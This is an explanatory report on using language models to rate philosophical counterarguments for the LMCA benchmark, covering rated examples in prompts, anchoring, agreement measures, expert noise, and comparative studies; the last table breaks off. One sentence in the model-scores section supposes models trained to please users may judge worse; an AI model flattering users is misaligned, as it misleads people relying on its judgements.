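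Experiments on other subjects have used similar designs. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) starts from 97 stories that people had rated, sets aside 20 per cent of them as a source of examples, and uses the rest to check the model's ratings before relying on it. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether answers respect human rights, models judge the same answers with minimal instructions, with detailed instructions and with four examples. Using the same three conditions for LMCA would show how much of any improvement comes from the full rubric and how much from the examples. The main *UDHRBench* comparison leaves out answers that people had labelled partially aligned, but LMCA's version would need to keep the middling cases, because the rubric is least precise for them and examples can help most.

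### The number, order and scores of the examples

Researchers have little control over the number of examples, because LMCA has only two or three for a typical position. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) considers using far more, but with LMCA this would mean borrowing examples from other positions. Those could show how the experts use the scale but not how they read the position in question, and a prompt with dozens of long positions would be expensive.

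With so few examples, it matters more which ones are chosen. In the study of stories, the researchers grouped the rated stories by score and picked representative ones from the groups to cover a range. This is rarely possible within one position in LMCA, but if a position has six or seven counterarguments, it would be sensible to choose examples that differ in their overall ratings and in the reasons for those ratings, rather than the first three on the list.

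The order of the examples is easier to deal with. The order of competing answers can change a model's verdict on them, and the order of rated examples might have an effect too. Since the rater has to run several times anyway, researchers could shuffle the three examples, which have six possible orders, between runs. Averaging the ratings would then cancel much of any order effect without extra runs.

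The scores themselves are a more serious concern because they may cause anchoring, the tendency to let a number one has just seen influence one's own estimate. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies models that see earlier scores before giving their own, and concludes that these scores make the evaluation less independent. It also cites earlier work in which anchoring persisted despite the usual countermeasures, so telling the model to ignore the scores may not be enough.

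But the researchers in that study assigned low earlier scores at random, so a good judge should have ignored them. They also note that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate their own when individual ratings are noisy. An expert's ratings of other counterarguments to the same position are useful information, and they are included to influence the rater. Researchers want these examples to change how the rater understands the scale without pulling every rating towards the numbers in the prompt.

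Suppose the examples pull a rater towards their average rating, so that its final rating is 80 per cent its own judgement and 20 per cent the examples' average rating. One generator writes a counterargument that deserves 0.9 and another writes one that deserves 0.1.

| Overall ratings of the examples | Strong counterargument (0.9) | Weak counterargument (0.1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
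| 0, 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The stronger counterargument is still rated higher in both cases, and by the same margin, although the margin has shrunk from 0.80 to 0.64. A constant pull therefore does limited harm to a comparison of generators on the same positions with the same examples. It does more harm to the absolute ratings, because the strong counterargument's rating falls by 0.09 merely because it is rated alongside worse examples. In practice, the pull may also be stronger when the rater is unsure. An unfamiliar argument would then be pulled more than a familiar one, which could change the order.

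*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses a design that could detect this. Before scoring an answer, the model sees a good answer, a bad answer, or one of each, along with their scores. In a control condition, it sees a scored answer from a different category. With LMCA, one could rate the same new counterargument beside only its low-rated predecessors, then beside only its high-rated ones, and see how much the rating changes.

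In that study, though, the example's score comes from the model, not an expert. This may keep the scale steady from one prompt to the next, but it cannot correct the model's mistakes. If Claude Opus 4's 0.9 for the failed reply about Aunt Dahlia went into the next prompt as an example, the rater would learn to repeat the error. LMCA's examples are worth including because experts rated them, although those ratings are the expensive part of its method.

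Results for one model rater may not hold for another, so *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) varies both the prompt and the model. It finds that the effect of a prompting strategy depends on which model does the rating. A team that replaces its model rater with a newer one should therefore test its prompt on the expert-rated examples again.

### Positions with too few examples

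The method works best for positions with both good and bad counterarguments. More than a third of the positions in the 2025 version of LMCA had only one rated counterargument. A single example can show how an expert read the position, but not what separates a good counterargument from a bad one. Researchers also cannot test the rater on such a position by holding out the counterargument, because that would leave the rater with no example.

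Having two or more rated counterarguments to a position doesn't guarantee a useful contrast, since many positions have only bad ones. If the only rated reply to the Aunt Dahlia argument were the failed one, the rater would learn that objecting to Premise 1 is a mistake, but not how to recognise the right objection. It might even infer that the expert considers the position sound and give every objection to it a low rating.

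Researchers could restrict the test to positions with a good spread of ratings. The ratings would probably be more accurate, but there would be fewer of them, and the selected positions may not be typical. A position that has attracted only bad counterarguments may be hard to refute, and leaving out the hardest positions would make generators look better. Alternatively, an expert could write and rate a good counterargument for each position that lacks one. This would take expert time once, but the examples could be reused for every later generator.

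### A generator that repeats an example

A generator that is given only the position may still produce an argument that is among the rated examples. This is likely for positions with a well-known objection. The model rater then only has to match the argument to that example and give it a similar rating.

The resulting rating may well be right. The rubric doesn't reward originality, so a new version of the successful reply about Aunt Dahlia deserves a rating near 1, and a generator that found it unaided deserves the credit. But the rating is little evidence that the rater can judge an argument it hasn't seen before. If many new counterarguments repeat the examples, the rater's overall accuracy will mostly reflect these easy cases. Its ratings of original arguments could be much less accurate, and generators that write such arguments depend on those ratings.

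A new text may also resemble an example without making the same argument, just as the two replies about Aunt Dahlia resemble each other. A generator could begin with the words of a good objection and then explain it wrongly, or fix the flaw in a bad one. Researchers could sort the new counterarguments by whether they repeat an example and have an expert rate a sample from each group. This would show whether the rater is less reliable when it has no similar example to follow.

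### Rating without examples

Leaving out the examples avoids all these problems. The rater needs only the rubric, the position and the new counterargument, so the method would work for any position, even one no expert has seen. The prompt is shorter, no earlier score can influence the rating, and the rater has nothing to copy. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses a prompt without examples, with the condensed rubric, to test models on LMCA's existing counterarguments.

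Without examples, the rater has to guess how an expert would read the position and use the scale. A capable model could do without examples for the Aunt Dahlia argument, where the quality of a reply depends on logic. For the position about forced relocation, where even the experts disagreed, a model without examples is unlikely to match any one of them except by luck. The case for examples is therefore strongest when the rubric leaves the most to judgement, which is also when the example ratings depend most on who gave them.

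### Choosing between two counterarguments

The model could compare two counterarguments to the same position and choose the better one, instead of rating one text at a time. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compares three formats: scoring each text alone, choosing between two texts, and ranking a whole list. To make the results comparable, the researchers convert scores and rankings into choices between pairs, then count how often these choices agree with the reference judgements.

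A model that chooses the better of two arguments doesn't need a scale, and it avoids most ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that models scoring responses one at a time very often gave two responses the same score, even when one was better. Averaging the scores from several runs also breaks many ties.

The main disadvantage is that the order of the two texts can affect the choice. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) mentions randomising the order, or asking for a judgement in both orders and averaging the results, as remedies. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* avoids the problem by scoring each response in its own prompt, as LMCA's method does.

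Direct choices also require many judgements when there are many generators. Ten generators form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 judgements per position, while rating each counterargument three times takes 30. Comparing each generator with a common baseline in both orders takes only 20, but then the result depends on the baseline. If the baseline is very weak, all ten generators will beat it and the comparison won't distinguish between them.

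Choosing the better of two counterarguments doesn't show how good either one is. One generator might beat another on every position even if neither ever refutes anything. To find out whether models can write counterarguments that an expert would rate 0.9, researchers need ratings tied to the expert's scale.

The rated examples could provide that link in a different way. The model rater could compare the new counterargument with each existing one without seeing any scores, and researchers could then look up the expert ratings. If the rater judges the new counterargument better than one rated 0.35 but worse than one rated 0.70, its rating should probably fall between the two. Hiding the scores would keep them from influencing the rater's judgement, but the result would be less precise than a direct rating. This method would also depend on the same supply of examples, since a new counterargument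 judged better than three bad ones could deserve any rating from 0.1 to 1.

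## How closely model ratings match expert ratings

Cooper and colleagues test how far they can trust a model rater by having it rate counterarguments that experts have already rated, then comparing the two sets of ratings. They use three measures of agreement, and a rater can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three measures of agreement

The current LMCA score is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Let *m* be the model's overall rating of a counterargument and *e* the average of the experts' overall ratings of it, and let *m̄* and *ē* be the means of these over the whole dataset. Then:

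*r* = Σ(*m* − *m̄*)(*e* − *ē*) / √[Σ(*m* − *m̄*)² × Σ(*e* − *ē*)²]

The correlation is 1 if the pairs of ratings lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Epoch AI reports the correlation multiplied by 100, so a correlation of 0.7 is an LMCA score of 70.

The rankings in the 2025 paper use the weighted pairwise ranking error instead. It takes two counterarguments to the same position and asks whether the model puts them in the same order as the expert. If the expert rated the first one higher, so that *e*₁ > *e*₂, the loss is:

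- 0 if *m*₁ > *m*₂
- (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / 2 if *m*₁ = *m*₂
- *e*₁ − *e*₂ if *m*₁ < *m*₂

If the model reverses the expert's order for two replies, the loss is the gap between the expert's ratings, and if it ties them, the loss is half that gap. For expert ratings of 0.45 and 0.43, the loss is 0.02 for a reversal and 0.01 for a tie. Emery Cooper rated two replies about Aunt Dahlia 0 and 1, so reversing them gives a loss of 1. Researchers average the losses over all pairs within a position, then over positions. Weighting by the gap makes sense because a gap of 0.02 may be noise, in which case the model that reverses it has not made a mistake.

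Random ratings had an error of 0.173 on the 2025 version of LMCA. A random rater puts about half of the pairs in the wrong order, so the average gap between two counterarguments to the same position must have been about 0.35. An error of 0.08 is therefore a little under a quarter of the error a rater would have if it got every pair wrong.

The custom weighted loss uses all seven ratings and looks at one counterargument at a time. With Δ for the difference between the model's rating and the expert's, it is:

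0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (centrality × strength)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

If the expert rated clarity below 0.5, the loss is just 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.5 |Δ clarity|. An expert who can't understand a text can't meaningfully rate its strength or correctness, so there is little point in comparing the model's ratings with the expert's on those two measures.

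Claude Opus 4's rating of the failed reply about Aunt Dahlia shows how the loss adds up.

| Rating | Emery Cooper | Claude Opus 4 | Difference | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
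| Total | | | | | 0.73 |

The whole loss comes from Opus 4 wrongly treating the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief as containing an "ought". As a result, it rated the reply high for strength, counted both of the reply's claims as true, and gave an overall rating equal to centrality times strength.

The choice of expert makes little difference here. Opus 4's loss is 0.71 against Caspar Oesterheld's ratings and about 0.69 against Chi Nguyen's. By the same formula, Oesterheld's ratings differ from Cooper's by 0.02, and Nguyen's differ from Cooper's by 0.045. Cooper and colleagues describe Opus 4's error here as one of its largest on the dataset, where its average loss was 0.242.

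### The right order with the wrong ratings

If Opus 4 had rated the successful reply 0.95, it would have put the two replies in the right order, and its ranking error for the pair would be 0. But anyone who looked at the ratings would conclude that both replies nearly refute the position, when one of them doesn't weaken it at all.

A perfect correlation can hide the same problem. In the invented example below, the model's rating is always 0.58 plus 0.4 times the expert's.

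| Counterargument | Expert | Model rater |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.72 |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the ranking error is 0, but the overall ratings are off by 0.37 on average. Only the custom weighted loss would reveal this error.

A generator's score is an average of such ratings, so a generator that wrote all three counterarguments would get 0.72 instead of the 0.35 it should get. By the rubric, 0.35 means a typical counterargument that does some damage, while 0.72 means one that poses a serious problem for the position. A second generator that should get 0.45 would get 0.76. The rater would still rank the two correctly, but it would shrink the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.04.

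If a rater's errors followed such a simple rule, researchers could correct them by fitting the rule on counterarguments that experts have rated and then applying it in reverse to new ones. Cooper and colleagues similarly suggest recalibrating models so that their ratings have roughly the same distribution as the experts'. But recalibration can't separate a good text from a bad one if the rater gave both 0.9. It also doesn't help if the rater inflates one generator's texts more than another's, because researchers would then need new expert ratings for each generator to fit a separate correction.

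Inflated ratings are a problem. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that before any extra training, Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model from Alibaba, gave an average rating of 0.72 to 58 model-written counterarguments that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Yet its ranking error in a separate small test was only about 0.11. A model can evidently have some ability to tell better counterarguments from worse ones and still rate very bad ones highly.

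The 2025 paper gives a similar warning based on mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the model's ratings and the expert's. Only a few of the best models had a lower error than a rater that gave every counterargument the dataset's average overall rating, a bit over 0.3. Such a rater is useless because it would give every generator the same score.

Cooper and colleagues see this mainly as a reason not to use squared error, because it rewards raters for avoiding extreme ratings. In their example, every expert rating is either 0 or 1 and a model is right 80 per cent of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its squared error is 0.20. If it answers 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error falls to 0.16, although the model is right no more often. This is a good objection if the aim is to find out which models understand arguments best, but it is less reassuring if the aim is to score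 a generator, because overconfident ratings then count directly towards the generator's average.

### How well the experts agree

Expert ratings are noisy, so even a perfect rater would not match them exactly. To judge a model's loss, we need to know how large a perfect rater's loss would be.

Experts rate each counterargument without seeing anyone else's ratings, and the dataset keeps the original rating if an expert later revises it, so their independent ratings can be compared. Cooper and colleagues used the first ratings by Emery Cooper, the primary rater, as the standard and calculated the custom weighted loss of three other experts' ratings against them. They did the same for ratings of the same counterarguments by GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

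| Expert | Counterarguments | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 ± 0.016 | 0.208 ± 0.018 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 ± 0.023 | 0.204 ± 0.033 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 ± 0.024 | 0.211 ± 0.026 |

All three experts' ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, by 22 to 33 per cent, although Kastner's margin of error overlaps with GPT-5's. The team concluded that the best models were beginning to approach expert performance.

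This comparison uses Cooper's first ratings, which helps because she later revised some of them after checking her biggest disagreements with the strongest model raters. Checking those disagreements was a sensible way to catch slips, but it may also have moved her ratings closer to the models' ratings. She didn't also check ratings chosen without regard to the models, so errors she shared with them were less likely to be found.

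### The 52-counterargument test

Two experts can differ because one has overlooked something or because they really disagree. To separate the two, Cooper and colleagues had experts rate a random sample of 52 counterarguments to 19 positions. Four experts rated all 52, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. The experts then discussed their ratings for seven to eight hours in two meetings, and also in writing. They were instructed to change a rating only because of considerations about the texts, not just because others disagreed.

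The average of everyone's final ratings is the closest thing LMCA has to a correct answer. The table gives the custom weighted loss measured against that average over all 52 counterarguments.

| Ratings | Loss against the final average |
|---|---|
| Experts' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Emery Cooper, after checking her own ratings | 0.077 |
| Emery Cooper, first ratings | 0.123 |
| All experts' first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
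| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

Cooper checked her ratings before she had seen anyone else's, and this alone removed more than a third of her loss. Much of the noise in the first ratings therefore came from things that an expert could put right by looking again, not from differences in philosophical judgement. (She could consult the best model raters while she did this, but felt that they added little.)

The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5 because the final average includes each expert's own ratings, which pull it towards that expert, but doesn't include GPT-5's. Hours of discussion can also make people's ratings more similar for reasons other than the merits of the case, whatever the instructions were. The true gap between GPT-5 and the experts was probably somewhat smaller than the gap in the table. On the smaller set that all six people had rated, GPT-5's loss was 0.153 and the highest loss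 for an expert's first ratings was 0.149.

If we treat the final average as the truth, a perfect rater would have a loss of 0.126 against Cooper's first ratings and 0.079 against her checked ones. GPT-5's loss against her first ratings was 0.206, so much of the model's apparent error is noise in those ratings. This is a good reason for experts to check old ratings as well as add new ones. The team planned to do more of both kinds of checking, and to add harder arguments so that the best models would not reach the ceiling.

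The same test included only nineteen positions, which is too few to measure ranking error well. The experts' first ratings had ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024. GPT-5's was 0.068, with a margin of error of 0.07.

Discussion reduced nearly all of the large disagreements to a difference of at most 0.3 between any two experts. Three disagreements remained large. One was about the person born without legs, another was about forced relocation, and in the third the experts still found each other's interpretations of the text implausible.

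We can use the custom weighted loss to compare these disagreements with a model's mistake. Oesterheld's ratings of the counterargument about the person born without legs differ from Cooper's by about 0.40, which is more than half of Opus 4's loss of 0.73 on the failed reply about Aunt Dahlia. A model with a loss of 0.40 on the first counterargument might just agree with Oesterheld. But no expert's rating of the Aunt Dahlia reply is close to Opus 4's, so we can safely call Opus 4's rating an error.

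### The current ceiling

For the current LMCA score, Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that the best possible ratings would correlate at about 0.85 with the expert ratings. Even an ideal rater would therefore account for only about 72 per cent (0.85 squared) of the variation in the expert ratings.

The ceiling is an estimate, not a strict limit. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the counterarguments, and more than half of them have no other rating. A model could therefore in principle score above 85 by learning her particular leanings, including ones the other experts would reject. Including her ratings of other counterarguments in the prompt gives a model more opportunity to do this. A score of 90 might then mean that the model was good at predicting Cooper's ratings, not that it judged arguments better than the experts do.

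### How models have scored

The 2025 paper ranks about forty models by ranking error, using the baseline prompt without examples, and ranks most of them by the custom weighted loss too. The table lists some of them. All these models are now old, so the table is mainly useful for what it shows about the measures.

| Model | Ranking error | Custom weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
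| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.127 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | not given |

The margins of error for the ranking error are around 0.02, so the order of the first three is uncertain. But the general pattern is clear. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Cooper and colleagues had considered that more capable models might be worse judges of philosophy if their developers had trained them harder to please users, or had made them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

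The two columns sometimes rank the models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at putting counterarguments in the right order than GPT-5 nano, which was not far from random. Yet GPT-5 nano had a slightly lower custom weighted loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the better choice for comparing two counterarguments, but its ratings were on average no closer to the expert's. Ranking error alone would have made it look like a much safer choice for scoring a generator than it was.

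More recent results are better. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from August 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050, compared with 0.090 for Opus 4.1 a year earlier. Qwen 3.6-27B had an error of 0.100, about the same as Opus 4's in 2025. The newer figures average three ratings of each counterargument and come from a small evaluation, so the comparison between years is rough. Still, the difference in procedure is unlikely to explain all of an improvement this large.

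The highest figure that Cooper and colleagues announced in August 2026, 73.6 for Claude Opus 5, is a score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which includes LMCA as well as the tests of logical consistency and decision theory. The public leaderboard, from which Epoch AI takes its data, lists LMCA separately.

The weights of the index set a lower bound on Opus 5's LMCA score. Perfect scores on the other two tests would contribute 40 points, so LMCA must contribute at least 33.6. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index, so the LMCA score must be at least 33.6 / 0.6 = 56, give or take a few points for the margin of error. If Opus 5 averaged 85 on the other two tests, its LMCA score would be 66. Cooper and colleagues report that the best LMCA scores were still well below the ceiling of 85, and they loosely expect models to start reaching it around August 2027.

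A correlation in this range leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single counterargument. If we predict the expert's rating from the model's using the best-fitting straight line, the typical error is √(1 − *r*²) times the spread of the expert ratings. That is 71 per cent of the spread at a correlation of 0.7, and 53 per cent at the ceiling of 0.85. An average over hundreds of positions can be much more accurate, but only if the errors are not all in the same direction.

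Results also depend on the prompt and the exact model version. The prompt that the team used to get all seven ratings is not public, so *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* uses its own. With that prompt, Google's open models Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B had custom weighted losses of 0.355 and 0.318. The researchers note that these losses are not comparable with those in the table above.

The same model can be compared before and after training. Training the Gemma models to be averse to risk did not measurably change how well they rated counterarguments, but training them to adopt an unrelated persona, as a control, raised their losses to 0.378 and 0.347. So a model may become a worse rater after training unrelated to rating arguments, and a figure for one version cannot be assumed to hold for the next.

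### Whether longer reasoning helps

Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that "thinking" modes hardly help model raters. They compared ten pairs of models with and without thinking. The ranking error was lower with thinking in six pairs, higher in three and the same in one. For Claude Opus 4.1 it fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while for Claude Sonnet 4 it rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Most of the differences across the ten pairs are well within the margins of error.

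The experiment tested whether a long hidden train of thought improves ratings compared with a shorter visible one. The baseline prompt tells every model to think step by step, so the models without a thinking mode also wrote out some reasoning before they gave a number. The results therefore don't show that models rate arguments equally well without reasoning.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compares reasoning with no reasoning at all.

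| Model | Ranking error without reasoning | Ranking error with reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 | 23% |

For Opus 4.8, the researchers turned off extended thinking, asked for only a number, and averaged eight answers. With reasoning, they averaged only three, so the improvement doesn't come from averaging more answers. The post gives no margins of error for these figures, and two models are not enough to show that stronger models gain more from reasoning.

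The 2025 result is therefore out of date as a guide to current models, but the newer experiment does not directly contradict it. A direct test would run the same current model with the same step-by-step prompt at low and high reasoning effort, and nobody has published one. If thinking modes failed to help in 2025 because developers trained them on mathematics and code, the result may also change as developers train on a wider range of tasks.

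### Why these figures don't settle the accuracy of the method

The results so far are for counterarguments that were already in the dataset, and the 2025 rankings come from a prompt without rated examples, so none of these results are for the method itself.

The August 2026 post describes the ratings as "fairly accurate" but gives no figure to support this, and there is none in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, the 2025 paper or Epoch AI's description of the benchmark. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* does test a rater on counterarguments it has not seen, but the researchers trained that rater on expert ratings instead of giving it examples in the prompt.

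The claim is plausible because the people making it built the dataset, have seen many model ratings, and know well how an expert would rate a counterargument. Current models also do fairly well on LMCA without examples, and there are good reasons to think that examples help. But "fairly accurate" could describe a rater that is almost as good as a second expert, or one that usually tells good counterarguments from bad ones but is often wrong by 0.3. Either could find large differences between generators, but only the first could measure small ones.

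New counterarguments may also be harder to rate because they are more alike in quality. LMCA ranges from worthless replies to complete refutations, and this wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Suppose a rater's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the quality of the counterarguments has a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation between the ratings and true quality is 0.3 / √(0.3² + 0.2²), or 0.83. If the counterarguments all come from one capable generator and the standard deviation of their quality is only 0.1, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the rater's errors are no larger.

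So even if we knew a rater's LMCA score precisely, we could not assume the same correlation for a new set of counterarguments. The rater's average error, in points on the 0-to-1 scale, would be more likely to stay about the same, provided that the new texts are no harder to judge.

### Testing the method on existing counterarguments

Researchers could measure the method's accuracy with the same test that could measure the effect of rated examples, in which a model rates an already rated counterargument as if it were new. The test needs no new expert ratings. For each position with at least two rated counterarguments, researchers would hide the expert's rating of each counterargument in turn and compare the model's rating with it. The 2025 version of LMCA had 279 such positions, and the current version should have more.

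A useful baseline, which requires no judgement, is to give the hidden counterargument the average rating of the examples. If the model rater's ratings are no closer to the experts' than this baseline, the model adds nothing to the expert ratings it was given.

The rule also shows why researchers should use more than one measure. Suppose an expert rated three counterarguments to a position 0, 0.5 and 1.

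| Hidden counterargument | Average of the other two |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

The rule puts the three in exactly the wrong order because removing a high rating always lowers the average of the rest, and removing a low one raises it. A model that relied heavily on the examples' ratings would therefore have a high ranking error within positions. But its ratings could still correlate positively with the experts' over the whole dataset, because some positions have mostly good counterarguments and others have only bad ones. The correlation would then reflect the model's knowledge of which kind of position it was looking at, which it could already get from the examples.

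This test is easy when the hidden counterargument makes the same point as one of the examples, so researchers should report those cases separately. People wrote about half of the counterarguments in the 2025 version, so a good result on the full set would not guarantee a good result on the model-written half, which is what matters for scoring generators. The model-written texts in LMCA also come from older models than researchers would want to test now.

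### Testing it on new counterarguments

Only new expert ratings can overcome the second limit. Several current generators would each write counterarguments to the same positions, and the model rater would rate them as usual. Experts would then rate a random sample of the counterarguments without knowing which generator wrote each one or what rating the model rater gave it.

At least two experts should rate every text in the sample. One should be Emery Cooper, because the examples in the prompt carry her ratings. If the model's ratings were much closer to hers than to the second expert's, the model would probably have picked up some of her personal leanings from the examples. The second expert's ratings also provide a standard for "fairly accurate". If the model's loss against Cooper is no higher than the second expert's, the model is about as good a substitute for her as another expert would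 be.

Two experts could each rate 200 short counterarguments in a manageable 33 to 100 hours combined, at 5 to 15 minutes per rating. If the true correlation were 0.7, the margin of error would be about 0.07 either way with 200 counterarguments and about 0.14 with 50.

Researchers should also report the average of the model's rating minus the expert's for each generator, because none of the three measures distinguishes ratings that are too high from ratings that are too low. The correlation and the ranking error ignore a constant shift, and the custom weighted loss treats a rating that is 0.2 too high the same as one that is 0.2 too low. If the average difference is 0.20 for one generator and 0.05 for another, the first generator's average rating is inflated by 0.15 relative to the second's, and rating more counterarguments with the same model will not correct this.

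## What other studies of machine-rated counterarguments found

The method has no published accuracy figure, so the closest evidence comes from studies in which people and models rated the same counterarguments or similar texts. Their results range from a correlation of 0.82 to agreement barely better than chance. Much of this variation probably comes from differences in who the human raters were, what they judged and how the researchers calculated agreement.

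### Crowd workers and short debate arguments

The highest figure comes from *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri, 2025), which tested whether web search helps models write counterarguments. The study took arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it, and condensed each to about three sentences. Each argument had five counterarguments. Command R+ and Mistral-7B-Instruct each wrote one with web search results in the prompt and one without, and the fifth was a human reply from the forum, condensed in the same way.

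Four crowd workers from Prolific who had passed test questions rated a sample of 75 counterarguments. They scored each from 1 to 3 for opposition, relatedness, specificity, factuality and persuasiveness, and three models followed the same instructions. The researchers added up the five scores, ranked the texts by their totals and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the crowd workers' ranking. Prometheus and JudgeLM, two open models trained specifically to rate text, had somewhat lower correlations.

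That figure measures something different from the ceiling of 0.85 that Cooper and colleagues estimate for LMCA, although the two look close. None of the five scores measures whether a counterargument refutes its target. The failed reply about Aunt Dahlia opposes the position, is related to it and makes a specific objection, so it could get a good total despite its fatal mistake. Yeginbergen and colleagues also removed philosophical and deeply subjective topics, which make up much of LMCA, because models tended to give generic, cautious answers to them. The result is good evidence that a model can reproduce lay readers' impressions of short, factual counterarguments, but it is little evidence of how well a model would match an expert's ratings on free will or decision theory.

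The crowd workers and all three models ranked the human counterarguments last, whereas in LMCA the weak counterarguments are more often model-written. One possible reason is that the researchers cut the forum replies from an average of 30 sentences to three. The raters' tastes may have mattered too. On controversial topics, counterarguments that began by acknowledging the other side scored better than those that went straight to the facts. The LMCA rubric does not reward such an opening.

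Earlier researchers had trained small raters on material from the same forum. For *Argue with Me Tersely* (2023), Lin, Ye and colleagues had 24 annotators with debating experience pick out the sentences in forum replies that countered a quoted sentence. They then trained Arg-Judge, a rater built on the small language model BERT, to put four candidates in order:

1. a sentence that the annotators had picked
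2. another sentence from the same conversation
3. a stock evasive reply
4. a sentence from a different conversation

This teaches a rater to recognise a relevant rebuttal, but not to tell a sound rebuttal from a fallacious one, since the annotators could have picked either. Five people also compared the outputs of three systems and preferred the one that Arg-Judge scored highest, ranking it first 62 per cent of the time. However, that system had used the same trained model to choose among its own drafts, so its high Arg-Judge score was partly a result of that selection.

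### How far crowd workers agree with experts

If crowd workers and experts judged arguments alike, a model that matched one group would match the other. Dhole, Shu and Agichtein (2025) report in *ConQRet* how far this holds for an older collection of 320 arguments from debate websites. Experts had rated each argument low, medium or high on 15 qualities, and crowd workers had rated the arguments too. The researchers had GPT-4o rate all 15 qualities in one prompt and averaged the ratings from three runs, each with the qualities in a different order.

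Their measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance. The table gives some of the results.

| Quality | Crowd workers and experts | GPT-4o and experts |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Clarity | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Cogency (acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises) | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Local sufficiency (the premises give enough support for the conclusion) | 0.18 | 0.57 |
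| Global sufficiency (the text rebuts the objections one would expect) | −0.17 | 0.53 |
| Overall quality | 0.43 | 0.48 |

The crowd workers agreed with the experts moderately well about arrangement and clarity, but poorly about whether the reasons supported the conclusion, which is the quality closest to strength in the LMCA rubric. Their figure of 0.43 for overall quality does not show this weakness. A model's agreement with crowd workers is therefore a poor guide to how well it would agree with expert ratings of strength.

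GPT-4o agreed with the experts much better than the crowd workers did on these qualities. This result is more relevant to LMCA than the correlation of 0.82, because it measures agreement with experts and the qualities include soundness. However, the agreement was only moderate, and the ratings used a three-level scale and covered popular debates.

The figures also depended heavily on the prompt. For overall quality, alpha was 0.35, 0.50 or 0.46 depending on the order in which the prompt listed the 15 qualities. When Dhole and colleagues had people rate 25 longer arguments, GPT-4o's agreement with those people ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across prompts. LMCA's rubric requires seven ratings at once, so the order of its definitions could matter too. Researchers could shuffle both the definitions and the rated examples between runs.

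### Agreement between averages

*Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that models can replace human raters of counterarguments. Master's students at a Swedish university had a model argue for one of four theses, such as that humans are born with a capacity for language, and then wrote counterarguments of at least 300 words without AI. One teacher, two fellow students and six models rated each of the 35 valid submissions from 1 to 5 for focus, logic, content, style, correctness and references.

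The researchers conclude that the models' ratings generally align with people's. Agreement with the teacher, measured by Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance, was 0.33 for five of the models and 0.17 for the sixth. The table shows average scores for some of the raters.

| Rater | Focus | Logic | Content | Style | Correctness | References | Reported AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.94 | 4.31 | 3.80 | 4.06 | 4.11 | 3.97 | 1 |
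| First student review | 4.80 | 4.34 | 4.29 | 3.91 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 1 |
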